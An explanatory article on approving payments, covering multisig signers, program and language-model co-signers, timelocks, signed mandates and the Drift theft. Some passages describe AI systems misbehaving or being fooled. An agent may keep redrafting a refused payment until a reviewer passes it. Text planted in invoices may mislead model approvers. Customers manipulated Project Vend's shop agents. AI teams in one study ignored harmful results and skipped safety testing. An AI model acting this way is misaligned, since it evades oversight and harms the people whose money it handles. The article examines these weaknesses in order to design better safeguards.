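*Multisig SOP* goes further and sets rules for how signers work. Signers should use a hardware device and a computer reserved for signing, and must never reveal that they are signers. They must be available to review a transaction within 48 hours, or 24 in an emergency, and must rehearse every quarter if the wallet is seldom used. Anyone replacing a lost key has to appear on a video call, which prevents a thief from supplying a new key by email.

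Keeping signers' identities secret protects them from thieves and kidnappers, but it also prevents customers from checking whether the signers are independent. An outside auditor who knows the names could publish only how many employers the signers work for and how many device models they use, information that would have helped Multichain's customers.

The procedures can also lead signers to make the same mistake. *Multisig SOP* sends every signer to the same program to compute hashes and suggests the same service for simulations. A good shared procedure probably makes each signer more careful, but a flaw in the program would mislead all of them. Having one signer decode transactions with different software would reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit. *Multisig SOP* already lets signers choose among simulation tools and hardware devices, but it doesn't instruct them to choose different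 ones.

#### Is an outsider worth the trouble?

A disadvantage of recruiting an outside signer is that they know less about the company's business. An accountant from another firm, for example, may not know whether the company needed office chairs.

Suppose two employees each approve 10% of bad payments on their own, and there is a 5% chance of a common-cause failure that makes both approve. A 2-of-2 wallet with both of them passes 6.0% of bad payments. Replacing one with an outsider who approves 30% of bad payments but reduces the chance of common-cause failure to 1% lowers the figure to 4.0%. So the outsider can be the better second signer despite missing three times as many bad payments. But if the outsider approves everything, the second signature checks nothing and the wallet passes 10.9%.

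A company can measure part of the dependence between two signers by sending both the same 200 test payments that should be rejected. If each signer misses 10% of them independently, about two payments should get past both. If ten do, the signers probably share a blind spot, and those ten payments may show what it is. This test can't detect a shared weakness that only a thief would use, such as an administrator's account that can access both signers' computers. To find such weaknesses, the company has to trace who can access each key, including through old permissions that everyone believes have ended.

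## When the signer is a program or another AI model

An outside signer can be a program, which can check every payment at any hour. Several companies sell programs that co-sign a wallet's transactions or block them. Some apply fixed rules, some scan transactions for signs of theft, and some are language models that assess whether a proposal fits the task the user gave the agent.

### Fixed rules

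The simplest program signer compares a transaction with a list and refuses anything that isn't on it. Safe's wallets support this through guards, add-on contracts that check each transaction even when enough owners have signed. According to the Safe Foundation, a guard can inspect a transaction's destination, amount, instructions and operation type before it runs, and the state of the wallet afterwards. A guard could therefore cancel a payment that also changed the wallet's owners.

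Safe Research's *Fiducia* (2025) describes a guard of this kind. The owners list the combinations of contract, function and operation type they want to permit, and can set the largest transfer of each token to each recipient. If a company allows payments of up to $5,000 to Northside Supplies, the guard will block payment of the $18,400 bill no matter how many owners sign. The owners can then add the payment to the list and wait out a delay, such as 24 hours, or pay at once with an extra signature from a designated co-signer.

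A guard like this would probably have held the Bybit attackers' transaction for a day even after all three executives had signed it, because neither its operation type nor its contract would have been on the list. But a list can't stop payment of a false invoice from a listed supplier if the amount is under the limit.

A guard runs on the blockchain, so it doesn't go offline. But the Safe Foundation warns that if a faulty guard rejects every transaction, it can lock the wallet's funds.

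### Scanners that co-sign or reject

A scanner looks for signs of fraud that the owners may not have thought to write rules about. Gnosis' *Safe Watch Agent* (2025) describes one that becomes an owner of a Safe wallet and examines each queued transaction. It looks for large payments to unknown addresses, excessive network fees, blacklisted recipients and patterns that an AI model associates with fraud. It can sign or reject a transaction but can't initiate one.

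Commercial scanners also simulate the transaction. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* says that the security company's Cosigner simulates the raw transaction instead of relying on the website's description, and answers in under 300 milliseconds. Blockaid argues that Cosigner could have prevented the theft of about $285 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Drift in April 2026 by refusing a transfer of administrative control that human signers had been deceived into approving. However, Blockaid sells Cosigner and made this claim after studying the attack. The claim also depends on Drift having already set a rule against such transfers, which a simple list could have enforced.

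Writing good rules takes knowledge of both theft and the company's business. Blockaid's *Introducing Recommended Policies for Cosigner* describes a language model that drafts rules from a wallet's recent history. Ordinary code tests each draft against the past 90 days of transactions, a person approves the rules, and code enforces them. The model never decides whether a payment goes through, so text planted in an invoice can't trick it into approving one. But if the company has been paying a fake supplier for three months, those payments will look normal in the history.

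When a security company runs the scanner, the blockchain can verify the scanner's signature but usually not the checks behind it, as Safe Research's *Cosigners* (2025) points out. The customer has to trust that the company ran those checks properly. Gnosis publishes its scanner's code and lets owners run their own copy, which reduces this dependence.

#### A vote or a veto

A scanner can make a wallet less safe if it is just another owner. Gnosis says its agent blocks malicious transactions by submitting a rejection, but a transaction still goes through if enough other owners sign it.

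The table assumes that each human approves 10% of bad payments, that the scanner approves 20%, and that their mistakes are independent. (These figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | Approvals needed | Bad payments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Both | 1.0% |
| Two humans and a scanner as owners | Any two of the three | 4.6% |
| Two humans as owners and a scanner as guard | All three | 0.2% |
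| An agent, a scanner and one human as owners | Any two of the three | 28% |

In the second row, the scanner can sign in place of one of the humans, so the wallet passes more than four times as many bad payments as it did without the scanner. In the last row, the scanner can add the second signature to the agent's own proposal, so no human has to see the payment.

In the third row, the scanner has a veto. Safe offers this through Hypernative Guardian, a commercial scanner that works as a guard and approves, flags or blocks transactions according to the customer's policies. Removing it requires a signed transaction and a 24-hour wait, so an intruder who has fooled the owners can't switch it off immediately.

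### Models that judge whether a proposal fits the task

Suppose a manager asks for ten desks and the agent orders chairs from a regular supplier. The payment is under the limit and goes to an honest company, so a list and a scanner would both approve it. A language model could compare the payment with the manager's request and refuse to sign.

The best-documented AI models that act as signers approve computer commands rather than payments. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can send its approval requests to a separate reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve low-risk actions or riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. OpenAI says the reviewer also considers the security policy and the action's likely impact.

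If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, according to OpenAI's documentation. A payment agent with the same instruction might keep redrafting a bad payment until one version passed. If each version had an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one of 20 versions would pass about 33% of the time. The company could limit this by sending a proposal to a person after two refusals.

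Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that language models acting as approvers caught 98% of bad proposals when they read a summary built from the transaction, but only 30% when the summary came from the agent. Building the summary from the transaction seems even more important for a model than for a finance officer, who can at least phone the supplier.

The supporting documents are harder to handle. Claude Code's auto mode also delegates approvals to AI models. The newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that the approving model doesn't see the results of the agent's tool calls, so malicious text in a file or web page can't reach it that way. A payment signer that never saw the invoice would have the same protection, but it couldn't check the invoice. A reasonable compromise would be to give it only a few fields from the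 company's own records, such as the purchase order's amount and the supplier's previous account number.

### When the program doesn't answer

If a program must approve every payment, its failure can stop all of them. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, so someone has to decide in advance what happens to payments during those hours.

The payment company Stripe lets businesses that issue cards run their own program to approve each purchase. If the program doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines automatically, depending on the business's settings, according to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*. Approving by default keeps the cards working when the program fails, but it also lets a thief bypass the check by knocking the program offline.

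The automatic co-signer from Fireblocks, a wallet supplier, declines requests by default. Fireblocks' *Create API Co-signer Callback Handler* describes how the co-signer queries the customer's program before signing and proceeds only if the answer is "approve". If no answer arrives within 30 seconds, the request fails, according to Fireblocks' *Response object*. A thief who disables the customer's program can therefore delay the customer's payments but can't get one approved.

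Codex also refuses actions when its reviewer model is missing, according to *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found?*, a troubleshooting guide from the software vendor Aident. The guide warns users not to respond by giving the agent full access, which suggests that some are tempted to. A finance officer with month-end payments due might likewise give a payment agent full access if its reviewer were missing.

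Fiducia takes a middle course by letting the owners pay after the delay if the co-signer refuses or is offline. The delay gives them time to investigate, including whether a refusal was justified, but it helps only if someone does so.

A co-signing company can also go out of business. The wallet company Den normally requires its own service to co-sign every transaction, and Den's *Disaster Recovery* describes how customers can continue without it, either by appointing a replacement service or by sending transactions directly. Both take between 2 and 30 days, during which the customer can cancel an unauthorized attempt. Sending transactions directly bypasses all the customer's policy rules, so the recovery key needs at least as much protection as the wallet's ordinary keys.

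### Releasing money on an underwriter's signature

Even a good program signer loses nothing when it approves a bad payment. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the signer can be an underwriter, who charges for covering a loss and pays if it occurs. The design is for jobs in which the user must hand over money before seeing the result, such as a currency exchange. The user's assistant agent arranges the job, and another agent, the provider, carries it out.

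The money can move only if this condition holds:

A and (U or H)

Here A means that the assistant has signed, U that the underwriter has signed, and H that the human user has signed. Approval requires the assistant's signature and that of either the underwriter or the user. The user must also have paid for the cover or signed a statement accepting the whole risk.

The underwriter can ask the provider to put up collateral, which the provider forfeits if the job fails. The price of the cover, called the premium, is

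premium = p × (1 − s) × M × (1 + λ),

where p is the estimated chance of failure, s is the share of the money that the collateral covers, M is the amount at risk, and λ is the underwriter's markup. For a $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure, $400 of collateral and a 20% markup, the premium is 0.15 × 0.6 × $1,000 × 1.2 = $108.

If either the underwriter or the user can authorize a payment, it needs only one approval. Suppose the underwriter approves 20% of bad payments, the user approves 10%, and their mistakes are independent. If the assistant asks the user whenever the underwriter refuses, 28% of bad payments pass. Requiring both signatures would reduce that to 2%.

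The underwriter also judges whether a job is profitable to insure, which is different from whether the user should want it. It can profitably approve the $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure as long as it collects the $108, but a user who looked closely might not want the job. A person still has to pay the premium, but may do so without checking the payment being insured. Insured users may check even less, since they expect to get their money back.

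In exchange, the user gets compensation, which is valuable when nobody can reverse the payment. But the agreement covers only the failures it names. An agent may book the holiday for the wrong weekend without breaching the agreement, in which case the user isn't compensated.

Hua and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With accurate risk estimates and no markup, users bought cover for about 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ran out of money. With a 100% markup, they bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. Most worryingly, an underwriter that missed every risk priced its cover so low that users bought it for 82% of jobs, and it lost almost 48 times as much as the accurate one. These figures depend on invented behaviour, but real users could easily make the same mistake because an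 underwriter's prices are easier to see than its ability to pay.

### An AI manager and its shopkeeper

There is little public evidence on how well one AI model supervises another's spending. The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, customers talked Claudius into giving unwise discounts and free items. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

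The manager approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than 100. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of the item. The manager had apparently replaced some forms of excessive generosity with others. Anthropic says the shop may have started making money anyway.

The two agents also made the same mistakes, partly, according to Anthropic, because they ran on the same underlying model. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The manager's signature would have added almost no protection here, because the manager had the same gap in judgement as Claudius.

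Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius follow a procedure. Claudius had to check the cost and delivery time with its research tools before quoting a price. It also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a human still had to approve each purchase.

Project Vend was an informal experiment that changed several things at once, and many customers were trying to trick the agents for fun. It also used models from 2025. Newer models probably know more about onion contracts, but that doesn't necessarily make them better supervisors.

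### Why reviewers in AI teams miss problems

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Each team had a manager and eight programmers.

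The teams generally gave up more safety than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a company can't assume that upgrading the model will fix the problem.

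Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and more likely to ignore a harmful result, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task. The link was weaker for news recommendations.

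In some teams, a reviewer had to approve each piece of work before the programmer could finish it, much like maker-checker. The researchers tried separate reviewers, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it change anyone's work, and give the whole team a written safety specification.

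None of the tasks involved payments, and all the models were versions of Claude. Still, a company with several model signers could have a similar problem. Each signer might approve an advertising purchase that looks reasonable by itself, but together the purchases could go far over the month's planned spending. The company could give one signer responsibility for the total and the power to stop every payment.

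### What to leave to a program

The case for program signers is strongest for the tasks people do worst. A program can check all 2,395 payments from Coupa's agent without getting tired or giving up. Anthropic reports that auto mode's model, unlike the human testers, blocked actions at a steady rate no matter how long a session lasted. A steady rate may still be low, but it makes a program's weaknesses easier to measure.

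One sensible arrangement is to let a program hold suspicious payments for a person to review. Suppose 12 of the 2,395 payments are bad, and the program holds 90% of bad payments and 2% of good ones (invented rates). The finance officer then checks about 59 payments, which takes three hours instead of 120. About 11 of the 59 are bad, so the officer is no longer looking for something very rare and should be less likely to miss a bad payment. However, about one bad payment goes through without anyone reading it.

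The 90% figure may not hold against a fraudster. A program usually gives the same answer to the same transaction, and Gnosis offers a public demonstration of how its scanner would classify one. Owners can use the demonstration to evaluate the scanner, but a thief could use it to learn what passes. People are less predictable, which is an advantage here. The company could have the officer read a random sample of the payments that the program passed to check the program's error rate.

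If the signer is a model, the company should also avoid using the same one as the agent, since both would have the same blind spots. A model from another developer may help, although it could have learned from much of the same text, and a false invoice can mislead both. Having the signer check different evidence seems more useful than changing the model. A simple program that compares the account number with last month's could catch a fraud that two capable models miss after reading the same email.

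It is less clear who answers for a program's mistakes. Safe Research lists as an open question what should happen when a co-signer fails or goes rogue, and an underwriter answers only for the losses it agreed to cover. The finance officer can answer for the 59 payments on the screen but hardly for the other 2,336. The company needs to name someone to answer for those and give that person the authority to change the program's rules and enough time to test them.

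## From approval to execution

The finance officer has approved the $18,400 payment to Northside Supplies, but the money hasn't moved yet. Before it does, someone could change the account number, submit the payment twice or keep the approval and use it next month. Northside might also phone to say that the chairs are out of stock, and the officer would then need to stop a payment that was right when it was approved.

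An approval should therefore cover every term the signer cares about, work only once and expire after a reasonable time. The signer should also be able to withdraw it until the money moves. Binding an approval to its terms makes it valid only for the exact transaction the signer approved.

Safe's wallets do most of this. The hash ties each signature to one transaction, and the counter stops anyone from reusing the signature. But the ten fields that go into the hash don't include an expiry date, so an approved payment that nobody submits can stay usable for months. To cancel it, the owners have to execute another transaction with the same counter number, which takes as many signatures as a payment.

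### Tying an approval to an amount and a payee

European law has the clearest rule on binding, which it calls "dynamic linking". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets security standards for banks and other payment companies. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that the payer be shown the amount and the payee. The code that approves the payment must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.

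If malware replaces Northside's account with a thief's after the officer has approved the payment, the code no longer matches and the bank has to refuse the payment. A password alone doesn't protect against this, since the same password works for any payment. The American rules in Article 4A are looser, because their test is whether a bank's procedure was reasonable and they don't list the terms an approval must cover.

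Dynamic linking doesn't cover the invoice, the goods or the reason for the payment, so the account a code is linked to can still be the wrong one to pay.

The rule is also weaker for batches. Asked about files that might contain thousands of account numbers, the European Banking Authority answered that the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Read literally, this requirement doesn't tie each payee to an amount. If an agent's batch includes $18,400 for Northside and $900 for a cleaning company, someone could swap the two amounts after approval without changing the total or the list of payees, and the code could still be valid. A bank can easily do better by computing a hash of the whole file, which covers every line.

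### How long an approval should last

A short expiry limits the damage from a mistaken approval, but it can leave people too little time to review. An ordinary transaction on the Solana blockchain includes an identifier from a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once that identifier is too old, after about 90 seconds according to the wallet supplier Dfns. That period starts when software drafts the transaction, not when a person signs it. If a signer takes an hour on average to answer, and response times follow the same exponential distribution as in the earlier wallet table, only about 2.5% of requests get an answer in time.

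Solana therefore has an alternative called a durable nonce. According to Solana's *Durable nonces*, this stored value replaces the recent identifier and removes the time limit. The transaction still works only once, because using it changes the stored value. Custodians, which hold assets for others, needed more time to produce signatures, according to *Durable Transaction Nonces* from Anza, a company that develops Solana's software. Dfns tells customers to use a durable nonce for any transfer that may wait for approval, which would include most payments that an agent drafts and a person signs.

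A wallet can also avoid the problem by recording each approval on the blockchain separately. The proposal can then wait for days, while each signer sends a fresh approval within seconds of signing it. This also lets everyone see how many approvals a proposal has. When an approval uses a durable nonce, someone can hold it privately without the other signers knowing it exists.

### Drift Protocol, 1 April 2026

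Drift, an exchange on Solana, let any two members of its five-member Security Council change its most important settings. On 1 April 2026, attackers used approvals from two members to make themselves Drift's administrator. They then set Drift to accept a nearly worthless token as collateral, lifted the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against the token.

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by a security company, reports 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. The Hacker News (2026) cites another analysis that found the main vaults were emptied within ten seconds. BlockSec puts the loss at $285.3 million, while Drift's later list of stolen assets totals $295.7 million.

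#### How old were the approvals?

According to BlockSec, four durable nonce accounts connected to the attack appeared on 23 March, two of them linked to council members. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member and moved to a new configuration, which invalidated any approvals the attackers had collected. By 30 March, another durable nonce account had appeared, linked to a member of the new council. BlockSec infers that the attackers had again obtained the two approvals they needed.

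On this timeline, the approvals that worked on 1 April were at most five days old. *Drift Protocol*, a report by Nexus Mutual, a company that sells cover against cryptocurrency losses, says near the beginning that the attackers had obtained approvals months in advance, but its detailed account dates them to March. Even a two-day-old approval had lasted almost 2,000 times as long as Solana usually allows.

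The change of council cancelled the old approvals, even though nobody at Drift seems to have known about them. But according to Nexus Mutual and TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026), it also removed the timelock, the enforced delay before an approved action takes effect. BlockSec reports that there was no timelock at the time of the attack but doesn't say when it was removed. The security company Range says the delay had typically been 24 to 72 hours.

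BlockSec also suggests that the change made deception easier, because signers expect administrative requests while a council is changing. A company replacing a signer might want to postpone all other administrative changes until the replacement is finished.

#### How did the attackers get them?

Public accounts differ on how the attackers obtained the members' approvals. Drift's first statement referred to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals", which could mean that the members never agreed or that they thought they were approving something else. TRM Labs says the attackers tricked members into signing transactions that looked routine. Nexus Mutual says the attackers obtained the approvals through infected devices.

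On 5 April, Drift described a six-month operation in which people posing as a trading firm met its contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared software that may have infected two contributors' devices. Drift called these findings preliminary. In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group, but still didn't explain how the approvals came about.

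Both accounts could be true, since malware on a signer's computer can make a dangerous request look routine, as it did at Radiant. The difference affects what needs fixing, because a clearer screen doesn't help if malware can use the key without the signer's approval. Drift's relaunch plan addresses both possibilities by having signers use dedicated devices and check transactions outside the main signing program.

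Expiry would have made the attack harder in either case. Without durable nonces, the attackers would have had to submit each approval before it expired, in about 90 seconds. Unless they obtained both approvals at nearly the same time, the other members could have seen that a proposal to replace the administrator needed only one more vote.

#### Checking for old approvals

The security firm OtterSec (2025) had published a way to check for forgotten signatures more than a year earlier. A team first makes sure that no signer has a durable nonce account. One signer then signs and submits their approval, and everyone waits two minutes for any earlier signatures to expire. If nothing unexpected appears, the next signer does the same. With two signers, the waits add four minutes, a short delay for a change of administrator.

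BlockSec points out that a signer can't revoke a durable-nonce approval unless whoever controls the stored nonce value changes that value. A deceived signer also has no reason to try, because they think they approved something harmless.

Drift says it will disable durable nonces for all its signers, and Solana may remove them for everyone. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) reports that a draft published in November would require every transaction to use a recent identifier. The draft's stated aim is to simplify the rules for checking transactions, not to prevent another theft like Drift's. Custodians and exchanges that sign offline would have to change how they work, and they might reasonably object to losing a feature they use safely.

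### Approving one purchase or a range of them

The finance officer approves a payment that somebody has already drafted. A shopper who sends an agent to find something often has to give permission earlier, before anyone knows the shop or the price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, handles both situations with signed mandates. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, describe three kinds:

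- an intent mandate, which records what the user asked the agent to do;
- a cart mandate, which records the goods and terms that the merchant offered and the user approved;
- a payment mandate, which passes the authorization to the companies that handle the payment.

Suppose a manager needs ten desks. The agent finds them at Northside for $4,200, and the manager signs a cart mandate for those desks at that price. If Northside then raises the price to $4,800, the cart no longer matches what the manager signed. This arrangement is close to maker-checker, with the agent as maker. It requires the manager to be available when the agent finds the desks.

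The manager could instead sign an intent mandate for ten desks, costing at most $5,000 in total and arriving by Friday. If the seller accepts such a mandate, the agent can buy the desks overnight, without the manager present. But the signature, like a spending limit, covers a range of purchases, so the agent could spend $4,999 on desks the manager finds ugly.

The two kinds of permission also provide different evidence in a dispute:

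| What went wrong | If the manager signed the cart | If the manager signed only the range |
|---|---|---|
| Northside charged $4,800 after quoting $4,200 | The signed cart shows the lower price | The charge is within the limit, so the quote has to come from other records |
| The desks don't fit the office | The manager approved those desks | The agent stayed within its permission, unless the mandate gave dimensions |
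| The agent paid $5,600 | The payment doesn't match the cart | The payment exceeds the limit |

Neither signature proves that the manager read the terms or that the desks arrived. You et al. cite earlier work by Aviv et al., which found that a signed mandate can also leave out the context from which the agent built it. If a false product page persuaded the agent to choose a dishonest seller, the mandates might show a normal purchase. A company that wants to understand such a case should keep the pages the agent read along with the mandate.

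### When the wallet signs less than the mandate

A mandate helps prevent a bad payment only if something checks it before the money moves. For a card payment, the card issuer can check the merchant, the amount and the expiry date. For a payment in dollar-backed tokens, the token's contract checks only what the wallet signed and can't read the mandate. You et al. call the difference between what the mandate allows and what the signature allows the "authority gap".

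They mainly studied x402, a protocol from the exchange Coinbase that agents use to buy web pages and other online resources. A web server answers the agent's request with a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs an authorization, which a company called a facilitator checks and submits to the blockchain. The signature covers the payer, the payee, the amount, the period when it is valid, and a single-use number. These details meet most of the requirements for a good approval, but they don't specify which order the payment is for or which facilitator may submit it.

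#### Testing twelve ways to authorize a payment

You et al. listed nine ways a payment could depart from its mandate, such as going to the wrong payee, arriving after the deadline or counting towards another order. They worked out which departures each of 12 authorization methods would block, then tested 300 randomly generated mandates for nearly every combination of method and departure on private copies of the real contracts.

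All 31,800 trials matched their predictions. Every combination gave the same result all 300 times, so the trials amount to only 106 different checks. The table shows five of the methods. An allowance lets a named party take tokens from the payer later.

| Method | Fixes the payee | Limits the amount | Stops at the deadline | Identifies the order | Restricts who submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
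| Unlimited allowance | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Allowance for the exact amount | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Standard x402 authorization | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| x402 authorization that includes the order's terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mandatelock, the researchers' own design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standard x402 authorization is stricter than an allowance, which may not even specify the payee. In one common type of signed permission, the deadline limits when someone can create an allowance but not when they can spend it, so a manager who sets a Friday deadline could still lose money on Monday.

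#### What the 98.7% means

The researchers also examined real payments on Base, Coinbase's network. Their 60 short samples, taken between 4 May and 16 November 2026, contained 26,653 authorizations for the dollar-backed token USDC. Of these, 98.7% followed a path that let anyone holding the signature submit the payment. Nearly all the ones they could decode came from known x402 facilitators.

The signature almost never covers the restriction on who may submit a payment. So even if a mandate names one facilitator, the contract will usually accept the payment when it is submitted by another party.

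You et al. found that 98.7% of the payments were exposed, but they did not observe any theft, misuse or other harm. The payee and the amount were fixed, so someone who obtained a signature couldn't send the money to themselves. They could disrupt a purchase by submitting the payment before the facilitator did, or delay it until the deadline. The median deadline was 296 seconds away, although 0.6% of the authorizations had more than 30 days left.

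A merchant could also mistake one payment for another. In equal 20-second slices of the samples, about 40% of the authorizations overlapped with another that had the same payer, payee and amount. A merchant can't tell two such payments apart by those details alone, but can by recording which authorization belongs to which order.

The payments were tiny, with a median of about half a cent, and the sample covers one token on one network, so it provides little evidence about how often companies' larger payments have the same weakness. A missing order number would matter more for two $18,400 bills than for two web pages that cost half a cent each.

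#### What it costs to close the gap

Identifying the order requires no new contract. The wallet can compute the authorization's one-time number from the order's terms, and the merchant can repeat the calculation to confirm that the payment matches the order.

Restricting who may submit the payment usually takes more work. In Mandatelock, a separate contract receives the money, checks the facilitator and the terms, and forwards the payment to the merchant. The contract rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in the researchers' tests. Settling a payment cost about $0.00090, or 16% of the median payment, compared with $0.00072, or 13%, for a standard x402 payment. The difference may matter to a seller of web pages, but it would add less than 0.02 cents to an $18,400 bill.

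The larger drawback of the safer signature may be that the signer finds it harder to understand. When You and colleagues tried both designs in the MetaMask wallet, the standard payment request showed the merchant's address, but the Mandatelock request showed the forwarding contract's address, which is less useful to the signer. The European rule avoids this problem by requiring that the code be specific and that the payer know who the payee is. As the researchers suggest, wallets could avoid it by reading the mandate, checking it against the request and displaying the merchant.

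Mandatelock also depends on signing software that shows the manager the same mandate it signs.

### Time to change one's mind

All 12 methods have some way to revoke an authorization, but You et al. note that revocation works only if it reaches the blockchain before the payment does. A facilitator normally submits an x402 payment at once, so the payer is unlikely to revoke it in time. A timelock holds an approved transaction for a set time, during which someone can cancel it.

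#### What a delay costs

The cost is usually small for supplier bills. If the company borrows at 5% a year, paying Northside a day late would save about $2.50 in interest. Paying on time only requires the officer to approve the bill a day earlier. Trades usually can't wait a day, so a company that lets an agent trade has to rely on spending limits instead.

Changes to the rules are the best ones to delay, because they are rarely urgent and can put all the assets at risk. A company seldom needs a new administrator within the hour. Bybit's routine transfers didn't require a new wallet program, so delaying such a change would have caused almost no disruption.

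Emergencies are the main exception. If a company finds a flaw in its contract, a 48-hour timelock on the repair also gives thieves 48 hours to exploit the flaw. One solution is to let a signer pause payments immediately but make every other change wait. Pausing also has drawbacks, particularly on an exchange, where customers may be unable to close losing positions.

The timelock also has to cover its own removal, or an attacker who fools the signers twice won't have to wait.

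#### Why someone has to watch

A delayed payment goes through unless somebody stops it. Let D be the length of the delay, T the average time until someone looks at the pending transaction, and w the chance that this person recognises a bad one and cancels it. If the time until someone looks is exponentially distributed, the share of bad transactions that the delay stops is

w × (1 − e^(−D/T)).

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 50% and T is six hours. A one-hour delay stops about 8% of bad transactions, a 24-hour delay stops 49%, and a 48-hour delay stops 50%, so the second day adds almost nothing. If an alert reduces T to one hour, a six-hour delay stops as many bad transactions as a 48-hour delay did before. After that, the company can stop more only by raising w, for example by showing the watcher a readable description of the transaction.

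Drift had some public warning signs. Nexus Mutual argues that monitoring would have flagged the durable nonce accounts in the weeks before the attack and the removal of the timelock, and that a delay of 24 to 48 hours would have given Drift time to react. That is probably right, but only if someone had recognised the change of administrator. According to Drift's May recovery plan (Drift, 2026), the exchange paused at 18:31 UTC. That was almost two and a half hours after the takeover, even though hundreds of millions of dollars had already gone. A pending change of administrator would have been much less conspicuous than those losses. Drift now plans to combine its timelocks with real-time alerts, which seems more useful than a long delay alone.

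The watcher should be someone who didn't approve the transaction, since a signer who missed the problem may well miss it again. The alert also has to reach the watcher even at weekends, and through a channel outside any system the attacker might control, unlike the New York Fed's questions to Bangladesh Bank.

A company can test its two-day timelock by submitting a harmless but unexpected change and seeing whether anyone cancels it. If the change takes effect without anyone questioning it, the timelock is only slowing the company down.

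#### Who can cancel

It makes sense to require fewer people to cancel a transaction than to approve one. Under a 2-of-5 approval rule, two deceived members can start a bad transaction, but any one of the other three can stop it if one vote is enough to cancel. If cancelling also takes two votes, the member who notices the problem has to find and convince a colleague before the delay ends.

The disadvantage is that one dishonest or compromised signer can then block everything. If each of five signers has a 5% chance of losing their key to a thief, the chance that a thief can block payments is about 23%. This is annoying but usually recoverable, as long as the blocking signer can't cancel their own removal.

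#### Freezing the money afterwards

Issuers can often freeze stolen dollar-backed tokens, but ether has no issuer who could freeze it, so a thief has a strong reason to exchange tokens for ether quickly.

Drift's attackers moved $232 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum over about six hours, according to Nexus Mutual. They used a transfer system run by Circle, the company that issues USDC. Drift's recovery plan lists about $3.36 million as frozen in that system, less than 1.5% of the amount transferred. Drift still needed a seizure warrant to recover that money.

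A separate safeguard on the Wormhole bridge delayed two more transfers until late July. They were worth about $5.3 million at the prices in Drift's list of stolen assets. Together with the frozen USDC, they made up roughly 3% of the loss. That is a much smaller share than at Binance, which later obtained a worldwide freezing order, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Most of Drift's money was in four Ethereum wallets that investigators could monitor but not access.
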